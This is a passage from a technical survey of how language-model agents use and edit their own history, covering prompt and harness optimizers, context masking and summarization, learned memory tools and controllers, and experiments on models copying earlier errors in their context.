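Trace lets an optimizer change almost anything that a developer marks. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, restrict the edits to prompts and add the testing that OptoPrime lacks. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts and improves them in cycles:

1. It picks a candidate and runs the system on a small batch of training tasks, recording the model's reasoning, tool calls and results.
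2. A feedback function returns a score for each run, along with any text that the evaluation produced, such as compiler errors.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. GEPA runs the same batch again with the new prompt. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score at the end, but during the search it revises prompts drawn from all the candidates that are best on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. Revising this wider set raised the average score of the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the optimizer always revised the prompt with the best average so far.

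One of GEPA's prompts shows how an optimizer can condense a past run into advice for an agent. The agent answers questions that need two rounds of searching, and its original prompt for the second round was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version includes the instruction to target what the first search missed. It also gives an example in which the first search found the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second query should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The example presumably comes from a training task, and later runs get the advice without the failed search that led to it.

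With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. OptoPrime raised the average to 56.3 but lowered the scores on three of them. GEPA's testing and its varied pool may explain part of this gap, though Agrawal and colleagues were comparing their own method with someone else's.

Most of these benchmarks use questions and mathematics problems, so they are weak evidence about agents on long tasks. A smaller experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is more relevant. An agent wrote code for a specialized AMD chip, with up to ten rounds of revision in which it saw compiler errors and measurements of its code's performance. With GPT-4o, the agent's code used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. When GEPA also optimized the agent's prompt, the figure rose to 30.52%. An agent can therefore see its own errors while an optimizer also uses them, and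 here the optimizer accounted for most of the result. However, GEPA optimized the prompt on the same tasks used for scoring, and its feedback could include passages from technical manuals. Without GEPA, access to the manuals raised the original agent's score to 16.33%.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) independently tested GEPA on two recent models. On the math problems in MATH-500, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. It didn't help either model on HotpotQA, and with Qwen it kept the original prompt. Agrawal and colleagues had seen the HotpotQA score rise from 38 to 69 with GPT-4.1 Mini. But their system had to search for its sources, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with each question, which probably left less for a better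 prompt to improve.

Giummarra and colleagues also show how a tested artifact can be worse than it looks. Suppose an optimizer tries k candidates on the same n tasks and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if none of them is really better than the original, the winner will appear to be better by roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the original's. They applied this to SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions called a skill. In one run n was 50, k was 20 and σ was 0.24, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 8.3 points. The observed gain was 6.0 points, and on new tasks it shrank to 0.4. In another run, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the tasks that it used to select edits and lost 3.2 on new ones. The formula is only a rough guide because successive candidates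 resemble each other. Still, an operator who wants a tested artifact needs a large set of test tasks that the optimizer hasn't used.

### Editing the harness

Telling an agent in its prompt not to repeat a blocked move doesn't make the harness record which moves failed. Lee and colleagues' optimizer can rewrite both the agent's instructions and the code that builds its context, chooses its vision tools and checks its output. A new version replaces the old one only if it solves more of the practice tasks. Meta-Harness, covered in a later section, searches over harness code for coding agents.

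Access to the code seems to have helped. Editing the full harness raised success by an average of 12.7 percentage points across five kinds of navigation task, compared with 6.7 for editing a skill document alone. For tasks with a robot arm, the gains were 20.3 and 10.5 points, although editing the skill document alone raised success more on one of the five kinds.

Lee and colleagues also asked two much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve the harness in one attempt. These models saw some example tasks but didn't learn from repeated runs. On the robot-arm tasks, their harnesses reached 27.8% at best, while the optimizer that learned from traces reached 44.2% on its practice tasks and 39.4% on new ones. A weaker model with a record of failures beat stronger models without one, which is good evidence that the history helps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the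 optimizer had ten attempts and Lee and colleagues report the best score from each set of tasks. In several runs, the later versions kept improving on the practice tasks while their scores on new ones levelled off or fell.

### Compiling traces into a workflow

García-Carrasco and colleagues go further and remove the agent from most of the run. Their compiler, which is itself a language-model agent, reads successful traces of a recurring task and writes a workflow, a graph of steps with fixed routes between them. There are three kinds of step:

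- **EXECUTE** runs ordinary code, such as a call to the phone's alarm service, without a model.
- **DECIDE** asks a model to pick from a limited set of answers.
- **GENERATE** asks a model to write something open-ended, such as an explanation to the user.

The software that runs the workflow chooses the next step from the declared routes, and free text from a model can never change the route. In the weekly alarm task, the compiled workflow had 16 steps and called a model in two of them, once to identify the type of alarm and once to decide whether to move it earlier or later. A workflow that removed old songs from a music library needed no model.

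The workflows solved all 30 new instances of three tasks, and the original agent solved 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less. A workflow recovers its up-front cost after C/(a − r) runs, where C is the cost of the traces and the compilation, a is the cost of an agent run and r is the cost of a workflow run. For the alarm task this is $0.063 / ($0.001573 − $0.000034), or about 41 runs, which would take most of a year for a user who moves an alarm once a week.

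García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried the opposite design, putting all the raw traces for a task into one prompt and having a model write a program for each new instance. This also solved all 30, but it cost three times as much as the agent and about 425 times as much as the workflow. For these tasks, condensing the history saved a lot of money without changing the results.

The tests favored the workflows, since every test instruction also appeared in at least one trace, though with different data. When the compiler had only one trace, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 instances and the song workflow 2 of 10, because the compiler had treated details of that run as part of the procedure. With three traces, both workflows solved 10 of 10. All the traces came from successful runs, so they gave the compiler little information about what to do when a task goes wrong.

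### Surprises in the middle of a task

The main objection to outer optimizers is that an agent without its recent history can't adapt to a surprise. Suppose the booking agent has well-tested instructions, but the flight it has chosen sells out just before it books. If its context contains only the request, the original search results and the instructions, it has no reason to choose a different flight on the next attempt. An optimizer that works after the run can't help in time.

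Compiled workflows are especially fragile because a run fails if it reaches a situation for which the graph has no route. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe a system, PreAct, that keeps an agent in reserve for these cases (it is unrelated to Fu and colleagues' agent of the same name). PreAct replays a compiled sequence of actions on a graphical interface 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent could perform them, and hands control back to the agent when the screen doesn't match the expected state.

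One reply to the objection is that the optimizer doesn't have to wait until the end of the task. In Battleship, OptoPrime rewrites the policy after every shot. Nie and colleagues compared updates after every step with updates after longer stretches of play in eight Atari games, and the single-step updates did better in four of them. This shows that frequent updates can work, although the experiment didn't measure how well the resulting programs coped with surprises, only how well they played. Frequent updates also take more compute, since each one adds a call to the optimizer. In the robot experiment, OptoPrime's first prompt alone was about 7,100 tokens long.

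Another reply is that the artifact can keep state. The optimizer could write a booking program that stores rejected flights in a list and excludes them from the next choice. This is slightly awkward in Trace, because its graph can't represent a function that changes stored data in place, so the developer has to copy the data and change the copy. Still, it is a natural solution, and Lee and colleagues' optimizer produced a very similar one. It rewrote the harness to record which moves an obstacle had blocked and to put a warning about them in the agent's context before the next plan. With the final harness, the share of valid actions straight after a blocked move rose from about 44% to 68%, though the agent had also started to use its depth-estimation tool more often after blocked moves.

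The optimizer could change what the agent read, and it showed the agent more of its own recent errors. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the agent shouldn't see its failures. It fits better with the weaker claim that the optimizer should decide how the agent sees its history, and that showing it will sometimes be the right choice.

Both replies also blur the distinction they are meant to defend, between the agent and the optimizer. An optimizer that reads every result and changes the agent's behaviour before the next action does much the same job as a ReAct agent. Microsoft describes the Battleship player as an agent that "self-modifies its own behavior", even though OptoPrime does the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left open the question of "how to delineate the agent vs. the optimizer". The clearest practical difference may be how long a change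 lasts. A wrong lesson that a ReAct agent draws from an error disappears with its context when the task ends, but a wrong lesson in the artifact affects every later run until someone removes it.

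## Agents and controllers that edit the history during a task

In designs that fall between these two traditions, the agent reads its own history, but a fixed rule, the agent itself or a separate controller edits that history during the task. The agent draws its next action from π(a | x, E(h)), where the editor E turns the history h into the text the model reads. In a ReAct agent, E leaves the history unchanged. A bad edit usually lasts only until the task ends, but it can remove a fact the agent needs.

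### Fixed rules

The simplest rule is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent part of the history and drops the rest. Many coding agents use a milder version that hides only old tool results, which Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) call observation masking in *The Complexity Trap*. With a window of M steps, an agent at step t sees the observations from step t − M onward in full. The harness replaces each earlier observation with a notice that some lines were omitted, but keeps all of the model's reasoning and actions.

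The usual alternative to masking is compaction. In the version Lindenbauer and colleagues tested, the harness waited until 31 steps had built up, then summarized the oldest 21 and kept the last 10 word for word. Each later summary incorporated the previous one. Repeated summarizing limits the size of the context, while masking only slows its growth.

They compared the two methods in SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Each cell gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue:

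| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

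Both methods cut the cost by roughly half in four of the five setups, and masking solved about as many issues as summarizing without a second model call. Masking is a crude rule, and it probably did this well in large part because tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step in this domain. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces performance, but in the last row, Gemini with reasoning on solved significantly fewer issues under both methods, and the drop was larger with summarizing.

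Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop, but they didn't test this. With Qwen3-32B, masking lengthened the runs instead.

The right window length also depends on whether the harness keeps failed retries. A window of 10 steps worked well for SWE-agent, which removes retries that follow syntax errors. OpenHands keeps them, and its performance fell sharply with a 10-step window but recovered with a 58-step one, probably because failed retries fill a short window and push out useful results. An engineer who follows Ji's advice to keep errors in the context may therefore need a longer window.

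In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 201 of the same issues. The savings from masking depended on the provider's cache prices. When cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, a moving window made runs 76% to 116% more expensive than leaving the history alone. Neither method detectably changed how many issues two of the models solved. With the third, Qwen3.8-27B, summarizing was the cheapest option at both prices compared, but the model solved 7.8 percentage points fewer issues, the largest drop of any method. Each model attempted each issue only once per method, so a difference of this size needs to be replicated.

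Masking led the Qwen3.6-27B agent to fetch hidden material again about twice per run. Yang and colleagues found that only 12% of the tool output was provably out of date, so a rule based on age mostly hides text that could still matter. Masking helped most when the agent would otherwise have run out of context. GLM-4.7-Flash took 171 steps on average, and hiding old results in occasional batches raised its success rate by 7.8 points because fewer runs hit the context limit.

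Results vary more for agents that search the web or a document collection. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid all but the last five rounds of results. The effect ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8. The largest gain came with a medium-strength model and a good search engine, where the model had found the evidence but couldn't pick it out from the surrounding text. Masking fixed about three answers for every one it broke. The largest loss came with GPT-OSS-120B on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The scores are consistent with a set of 103 questions, which would make the loss five answers. The same model gained 8 points on another benchmark, so an engineer can't choose a masking rule from the model's strength alone.

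Zhang and colleagues never hide error messages, and they tested this exception on 100 questions. When they hid old errors too, the share of failed attempts to open a page rose from 18.6% to 22.6% with one small model and from 20.4% to 24.6% with another. This tests Ji's claim fairly directly, because only the visibility of old errors changes. The test covers simple faults such as malformed requests, where the message tends to show what went wrong.

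### Typed state

A transcript presents facts in the order the agent found them, including facts that have since changed. A designer can instead keep typed state, a record with named fields that each hold a fixed kind of value. The booking agent's record might contain the chosen flight, a departure date and a list of sold-out flights. The harness updates the record after every step and shows the model the current values. If the date field accepts only the form YYYY-MM-DD, the harness can catch 05/03/2027 before the call goes out. Voyager similarly begins each prompt with the agent's current inventory and surroundings.

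The search agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiments use a partial version. Every page an agent finds goes into a "page pool" outside the transcript, with a permanent number, its address and its text. Masking hides a page from the model but leaves it in the pool, where the agent can reopen it by number or search it for a phrase. When the harness showed the model only page titles, without exact addresses, failed attempts to open a page rose to 20.8% and 26.2% with the same two models.

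These agents still read a transcript, so the experiments don't show how well typed state works without one. A designer also has to choose the fields in advance, which is an obvious weakness. If the airline rejects a booking because the passenger's surname is too long, and the record has no field for that, the agent loses the reason when the step ends. A free-text field for anything unexpected would help, but it brings back the problem of deciding what to write.

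Other methods keep more of the transcript's structure. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) lists systems that condense a finished subtask into a short entry, move old material in and out of the context in pages, or organize the history as a dependency graph.

### The agent as its own editor

Rules based on the age or length of text don't account for whether the agent still needs it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *CTXAgent*, argue that only the model can tell that it has just finished a task and no longer needs the files it read for that task. Their harness gives the model two editing tools and one paragraph of guidance. The model can use one tool to replace everything before a chosen point with its own summary, and the other to replace individual tool results with one-line notes. The harness archives old tool results so that the model can recall them.

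Busch and colleagues ran seven current models through long sessions of coding and science problems, with and without these tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most consistently. Their sessions cost 16% to 58% less, and their scores fell by a few percent on the easier sessions and rose on the harder ones. Opus usually condensed its context three or four times per session, between exercises. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only one of three easier sessions, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. But in one 212-turn session, Sol wrote such long summaries that the run cost $26.29, compared with $12.14 for Sol in Codex.

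The main worry about this design is that the agent will delete something it needs. Busch and colleagues planted facts in the sessions and asked about them up to 200 turns later. When they compared harnesses using Opus and Sol, the only planted fact lost was in OpenCode, which condenses the history at a fixed length. But the guidance had told the models to preserve facts stated by the user, so this was an easy test of judgement. Less obvious losses may show up in the problem scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 71 of 80 science steps when it edited its context and 76 when it didn't, and Claude Fable 5.1's score on the harder sessions fell by 11%. With three sessions of each kind, differences this small could also be due to chance.

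A model can also learn to edit through training. AgeMem, the system in Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Memory*, has six memory operations, which the agent calls in the same way as any other tool:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | Saves a new entry in a long-term store |
| Update | Rewrites an entry in the store |
| Delete | Removes an entry from the store |
| Retrieve | Copies the most relevant entries from the store into the context |
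| Summarize | Replaces part of the context with a summary |
| Filter | Removes messages from the context that resemble a description the agent gives |

The training uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Each training task has three stages:

1. The agent reads background information in a casual conversation and can save parts of it.
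2. The harness clears the context but keeps the store. It then sends irrelevant messages, which the agent should filter out or condense.
3. The agent receives a question that depends on the information from the first stage. It can no longer see that conversation, so it has to retrieve what it saved.

The difficulty is that a decision to save something in the first stage pays off only in the third. Yu and colleagues have the agent attempt each task several times and give each attempt a total score R, which combines the quality of the answer with marks for memory management. If μ is the average score for the group of attempts and σ its standard deviation, every step of an attempt receives the same signal:

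A = (R − μ) / σ

Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean μ and standard deviation σ are both 0.5, so the advantage A is +1 for every step of the two good attempts and −1 for every step of the others. In a good attempt, a pointless operation therefore gets the same credit as saving the right fact early, and training can only tell them apart over many attempts.

Yu and colleagues trained two small models on HotpotQA alone and tested them on five benchmarks, including ALFWorld and other simulated environments. The table shows average scores:

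| Memory system | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 44.0 |
| Best of four existing systems | 37.1 | 45.7 |
| AgeMem's tools without training | 33.4 | 45.6 |
| AgeMem with training | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The tools alone did no better than existing systems, so the lead came from training. The models kept that lead on tasks quite unlike the training questions, which suggests they learned something general about using memory.

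Most of AgeMem's gain, though, seems to come from the long-term store, not from editing the context. It is good evidence that an agent can learn what to save, but it hardly tests learning to discard. Giving the larger model the tools for summarizing and filtering added at most 3.1 points across three benchmarks. The average prompt on HotpotQA was only about 2,100 tokens, while the strongest models in Busch and colleagues' tests waited until they had 50,000 or more before condensing. The trained agents also deleted stored entries only 0.08 times per question with one model and 0.22 times with the other, even though the score included a bonus for updating or deleting something.

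### A separate controller

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemCon, a small program outside the agent that decides how much stored experience from earlier tasks enters the agent's context, and when. MemCon does not change the current transcript.

MemCon models this as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The state has eight coarse features, such as the type of goal, the size of the store and whether the agent has just repeated an action. Of the nine possible actions, four retrieve different amounts of material, and the others insert a plan from an earlier success, search again with a different query, merge stored entries, forget some of them, or do nothing. The reward is 1 plus up to 0.3 for speed if the task succeeds, and −0.5 if it fails at the step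 limit.

In practice, MemCon uses a simpler method called a contextual bandit, which estimates how well each action has worked in each state without predicting which states will follow. The estimates sit in a table, so choosing an action requires no extra model call. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the estimated reward for that action in the current state, N is the number of decisions the controller has made in that state, and n is how often it chose this action. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions that the controller has rarely tried. The constant c sets the size of the bonus and was 1.4 for the model GPT-4.1-mini.

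Take an invented state in which the agent is stuck, with only three actions to keep the arithmetic short. The controller has made 20 decisions there:

| Action | Q | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve as usual | 0.60 | 12 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 6 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Search again with a new query | 0.40 | 2 | 1.71 | 2.11 |

The controller searches again, although ordinary retrieval has the better record, because two attempts are too few to judge by. If the task fails and this was its last memory decision, the controller moves Q 15% of the way towards the reward of −0.5, from 0.40 to 0.265. The total for searching again is then about 1.68, which is still the highest. The controller would go back to ordinary retrieval only after three such failures in a row. Because it learns from real tasks, its experiments can make users' tasks fail.

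Jiang and colleagues built MemCon around G-Memory, an existing store that organizes past runs as a graph, and compared it with G-Memory under fixed settings. With GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon raised mean success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 points across three agent frameworks and reduced input tokens by 10.9% to 24.1%. With the newer GPT-6 Luna, it beat G-Memory by 5.9 to 9.6 points. But other memory systems also did better than G-Memory with that model, and MemCon beat the best of them by 2.8 to 4.4 points.

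These figures come from single runs. In a separate test with five runs, the improvement on ALFWorld, from 59.7% to 67.9%, was clearly larger than chance would explain, but the gain of 1.2 points on GAIA wasn't. The learned controller alone reached 64.9% on ALFWorld, and the rest of the gain came from reusable plans and a handwritten rule for tasks that involve two objects.

### Weighing the agent against the controller

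The agent reads the request, the recent results and its own plan, so it has the best information about what it will need next. MemCon's controller relies on eight features, which let it detect that the booking agent has repeated a call, but not that the agent has lost the date format. Giving the controller more detail can make it perform worse, because it has to learn about each state separately. When Jiang and colleagues divided the features more finely, the number of states the controller encountered rose from 312 to 3,420, and success on ALFWorld fell from 67.9% to 61.2% because there were too few tasks to learn from.

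The controller has a record of outcomes, whereas an agent that deletes a note rarely finds out whether a later task needed it. In a stream of 400 tasks, Jiang and colleagues compared MemCon with a version that couldn't merge or forget stored entries. The full version was one point worse over the first 100 tasks and eight points better over the last 100, by which time its store held fewer than half as many lessons. However, MemCon scores each clean-up only by the result of the current task, which leaves out any effect on later ones. A variant that also counted the next few tasks did slightly better, at 57.3% overall compared with 56.8%.

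One experiment compares the two kinds of editor directly. Jiang and colleagues had a language model control access to the same store that MemCon uses, which required an extra model call. The language model reached 63.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 67.9% for the full version of MemCon and 64.9% for MemCon without its plans and handwritten rule. The difference between 63.4% and 64.9% is two games out of 134. The comparison also used GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model than those that managed their own context well for Busch and colleagues, so it doesn't show that a controller would beat a current frontier model, although the controller would probably still be cheaper to run.

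Training like AgeMem's could in principle give an agent both kinds of information, since the agent sees the present task and its training reflects the outcomes of many others. But this training requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. They can still have a strong model edit its own context and a controller manage the memory kept between tasks.

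Agents and controllers will sometimes remove the wrong thing, including instructions meant to keep the agent safe, so Ji's warning about irreversible compression applies to both. The page pool and CTXAgent's archive let the agent recover pages and tool results, but AgeMem's filter just removes the messages. If the booking agent used the filter to remove "failed date formats", it could also lose the error message that gives the correct format, and might have to send another wrong date to see that message again.

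## Whether recorded errors cause new errors

A failed action in the context gives a model evidence against repeating it, but also an example it may copy. Ji's advice to keep errors therefore works only if the evidence affects the model more than the example does. Decision theory gives the value of that evidence to an agent that uses it perfectly. This value is a useful baseline for judging how much real models lose by copying errors.

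### What the record is worth to an ideal agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower the result an ideal agent should expect. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. If U is the agent's utility, a its action and e the evidence, then

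E[max over a of E(U | a, e)] ≥ max over a of E(U | a)

The agent on the left looks at the evidence and picks the best action for what it saw, while the agent on the right picks one action without looking. The first agent could always ignore the evidence and do what the second one does, so it can't expect to do worse. It should expect to do better if the evidence might change its choice.

Suppose a call to the booking service has failed. With probability 0.4 the service was briefly down, and the agent should send the same call again. With probability 0.6 the date was in the wrong format, and the agent should send it in the other one. An agent that knows these odds but can't see the record should change the call, and it succeeds 60% of the time. An ideal agent that reads the record always succeeds. The third agent below reads the cause correctly but repeats its last call with probability c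 anyway:

| Agent | Success after an outage | Success after a format error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record, always changes the call | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reads the record, never copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the record, copies with probability c | 1 | 1 − c | 1 − 0.6c |

The record hurts the third agent when 1 − 0.6c is below 0.6, or when c exceeds two thirds. More generally, if a failure requires a changed call with probability p, and p is at least one half, the record hurts when c exceeds (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.9 that threshold is only 11%, because an agent without the record can be right 90% of the time by always changing the call. If p is below one half, copying can't make the record harmful, because an agent without the record would do best to repeat the call anyway.

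The example favors the agent without the record by giving it the information that a call has failed and what the alternative is. After a clean restart, an agent has neither piece of information and may well send the original call again.

Good's proof assumes that the information is free, that looking at it doesn't affect whether any action would succeed, and that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes further and argues that the conclusion is false in general. At least two of the assumptions fail for a language model. Each extra token costs money, and the text of a failed call can make the model more likely to repeat that call, whatever the text implies about why it failed. The theorem therefore describes what a record could be worth, but the value of c has to come from experiments.

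### Copying in imitation learning

Researchers who train programs to imitate experts encountered this problem before language-model agents existed. An imitation learner is trained on recordings of an expert to predict what the expert will do next. Successive actions are usually alike. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a tenth of a second ago, so a learner can score well in training by repeating the previous action, without learning what makes drivers brake.

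*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that giving a learner more information could make it perform worse. In one test, the researchers displayed the expert's previous action on the screen of several Atari games. Learners that could see it still predicted the expert's moves well, but they played worse on their own. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied learners that could work out the previous action from several past observations. The remedy was to train the learner to discard information about the previous action, except where it helped predict the next one.

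A language model also starts its training with a kind of imitation, learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. The comparison is loose because later training rewards the model for completing tasks, but it is a reason to expect c to be above zero.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a related fault in *Shaking the Foundations*. A model trained on experts' behaviour learns that an expert's action reveals what the expert knew. When the model later acts for itself, it may treat its own guess as the same kind of evidence. To see how this could affect the booking agent, let F be the format that the service accepts, a the agent's call and o the reply. An agent that knows its call was a guess should update only on the reply:

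P(F | o) ∝ P(o | a, F) × P(F)

A model that mistakes its guess for an expert's choice adds a factor for how likely an expert would be to make that call:

P(F | a, o) ∝ P(o | a, F) × P(a | F) × P(F)

Suppose two date formats are equally likely to be correct, and experts use the right one 95% of the time. Both agents guess DD/MM/YYYY and get the reply "Request failed", which the service returns for 90% of calls in the wrong format and 10% of calls in the right one. The first agent then gives its guess a 10% chance of being right. The second gives it 68%, and would send the same date again. If the reply had named the correct format, both would have dropped the guess, so this fault should do the most damage when error messages are vague. Ortega and colleagues' solution is for the model to treat its actions as interventions, which amounts to using the first formula.

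### Self-conditioning

The best-known experiment on how language models respond to their own mistakes comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025). Models were given a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn they received one word and had to reply with the running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies to "alarm" followed by "coach" are 88 and 57. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first turn.

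A model that is right with probability p at each step, independently, completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. At 99% per step, that probability falls below one half after 69 steps. Even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, dropped below one half within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an early error didn't automatically lower later scores.

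The decline could have come from the longer context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which they attributed to length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

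Larger models were less affected by length but not by errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but all got worse as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt, which is stronger in larger models.

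They also tried several remedies:

- **Shorter windows.** Showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns improved its performance, and smaller windows worked better. This task suits a short window unusually well, because the latest total is all that the model needs from the past.
- **Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt.** Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning still made more errors after a history of errors.
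- **Checking earlier answers.** Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their last total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect in ordinary prose. The experiment varied how much of a model's own earlier text was correct. Errors in that text led to more errors later, and longer text lowered accuracy even at the same error rate. The overall error rate of the earlier text had about twice the effect of the error rate in the last ten statements, so a short window that drops only old material might help less than it did for running totals.

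Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured the copying more directly. They put wrong answers into a conversation as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. On four-option science questions, a third of wrong answers would match the planted error if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Across seven small open models, the share that matched was 45% to 87% after two planted errors and 75% to 99% after ten. They chose the planted errors at random, so the models were often copying answers they would have been unlikely to give on their own. Larger commercial models were also affected, with accuracy on spatial reasoning problems falling by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

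The models also copied correct answers. On three of five programming problems, Sonnet 4.6 repeated a correct but unusual solution in all 50 attempts after five turns that showed it. The models therefore tend to copy whatever is in their context, which hurts their answers when that material is bad.

Nam and colleagues reduced this effect with training. Small models trained on conversations with planted errors were later 43% more accurate in the presence of such errors than models given ordinary training of the same kind. But the training didn't reliably make them better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts, which suggests that ignoring a wrong answer and finding the right one are different skills.

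None of these three experiments tests a complete failure record, because the history contains wrong answers but no indication that they were wrong. Ji's claim is about errors that come with a message from the environment. Without such a message, a model can only copy the earlier answers or start over. Self-conditioning is good evidence that c is above zero, but it provides little evidence about the value of the error message, which has to be weighed against c.

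Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA. They examined only failed runs and had no comparison runs without the errors.

### Errors that persist

A wrong answer can also stay in the history without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a stream of 400 records with its reasoning mode off and include a running count of them in each reply. Without intervention, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

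Serval then waited until at least step 100 and raised the count in one of the model's past replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval added a reminder of the true count before every later message, the model corrected the count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, every step after the altered one would be correct, because the model kept adding one to the last number it had written. That is a reasonable way to count, and Serval notes that the task nearly required it. But the user still gets the wrong total, and no one could find the mistake from the history without recounting.

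Serval also tested the reminder under constant distraction, with a block of irrelevant text before each message. The count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with an exact reminder at every step. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 runs had errors. A single reminder after the first error worked much less reliably. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight got the count right for at least five steps, but four of those later got it wrong again. These results support using typed state that the harness updates and shows at every step, provided the harness has the right value, which Serval's own program supplied in this experiment.

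Some late errors are unrelated to earlier ones. The model also had to flag records it had seen before, and it got worse at this after step 200. When Serval counted only steps whose history contained no errors of any kind, mistakes still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one machine. These error counts are small, but they suggest that removing every error from a history wouldn't be enough to keep a long run accurate.

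### Whether reasoning models are immune

Models that write long private reasoning before each answer did far better on the running total. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with this reasoning enabled were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only errors as after one with no errors. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, so they were presumably working from the words and the dictionary. The harness had also deleted their old reasoning from the context, and Sinha and colleagues couldn't tell how much this contributed.

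This result doesn't carry over to harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, a different group from the one behind Trace, gave eleven reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving it themselves. They chose problems that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. Some of the results for two mathematics competitions were:

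| Model | AIME 2025, no draft | AIME 2025, one wrong draft | HMMT 2025, no draft | HMMT 2025, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
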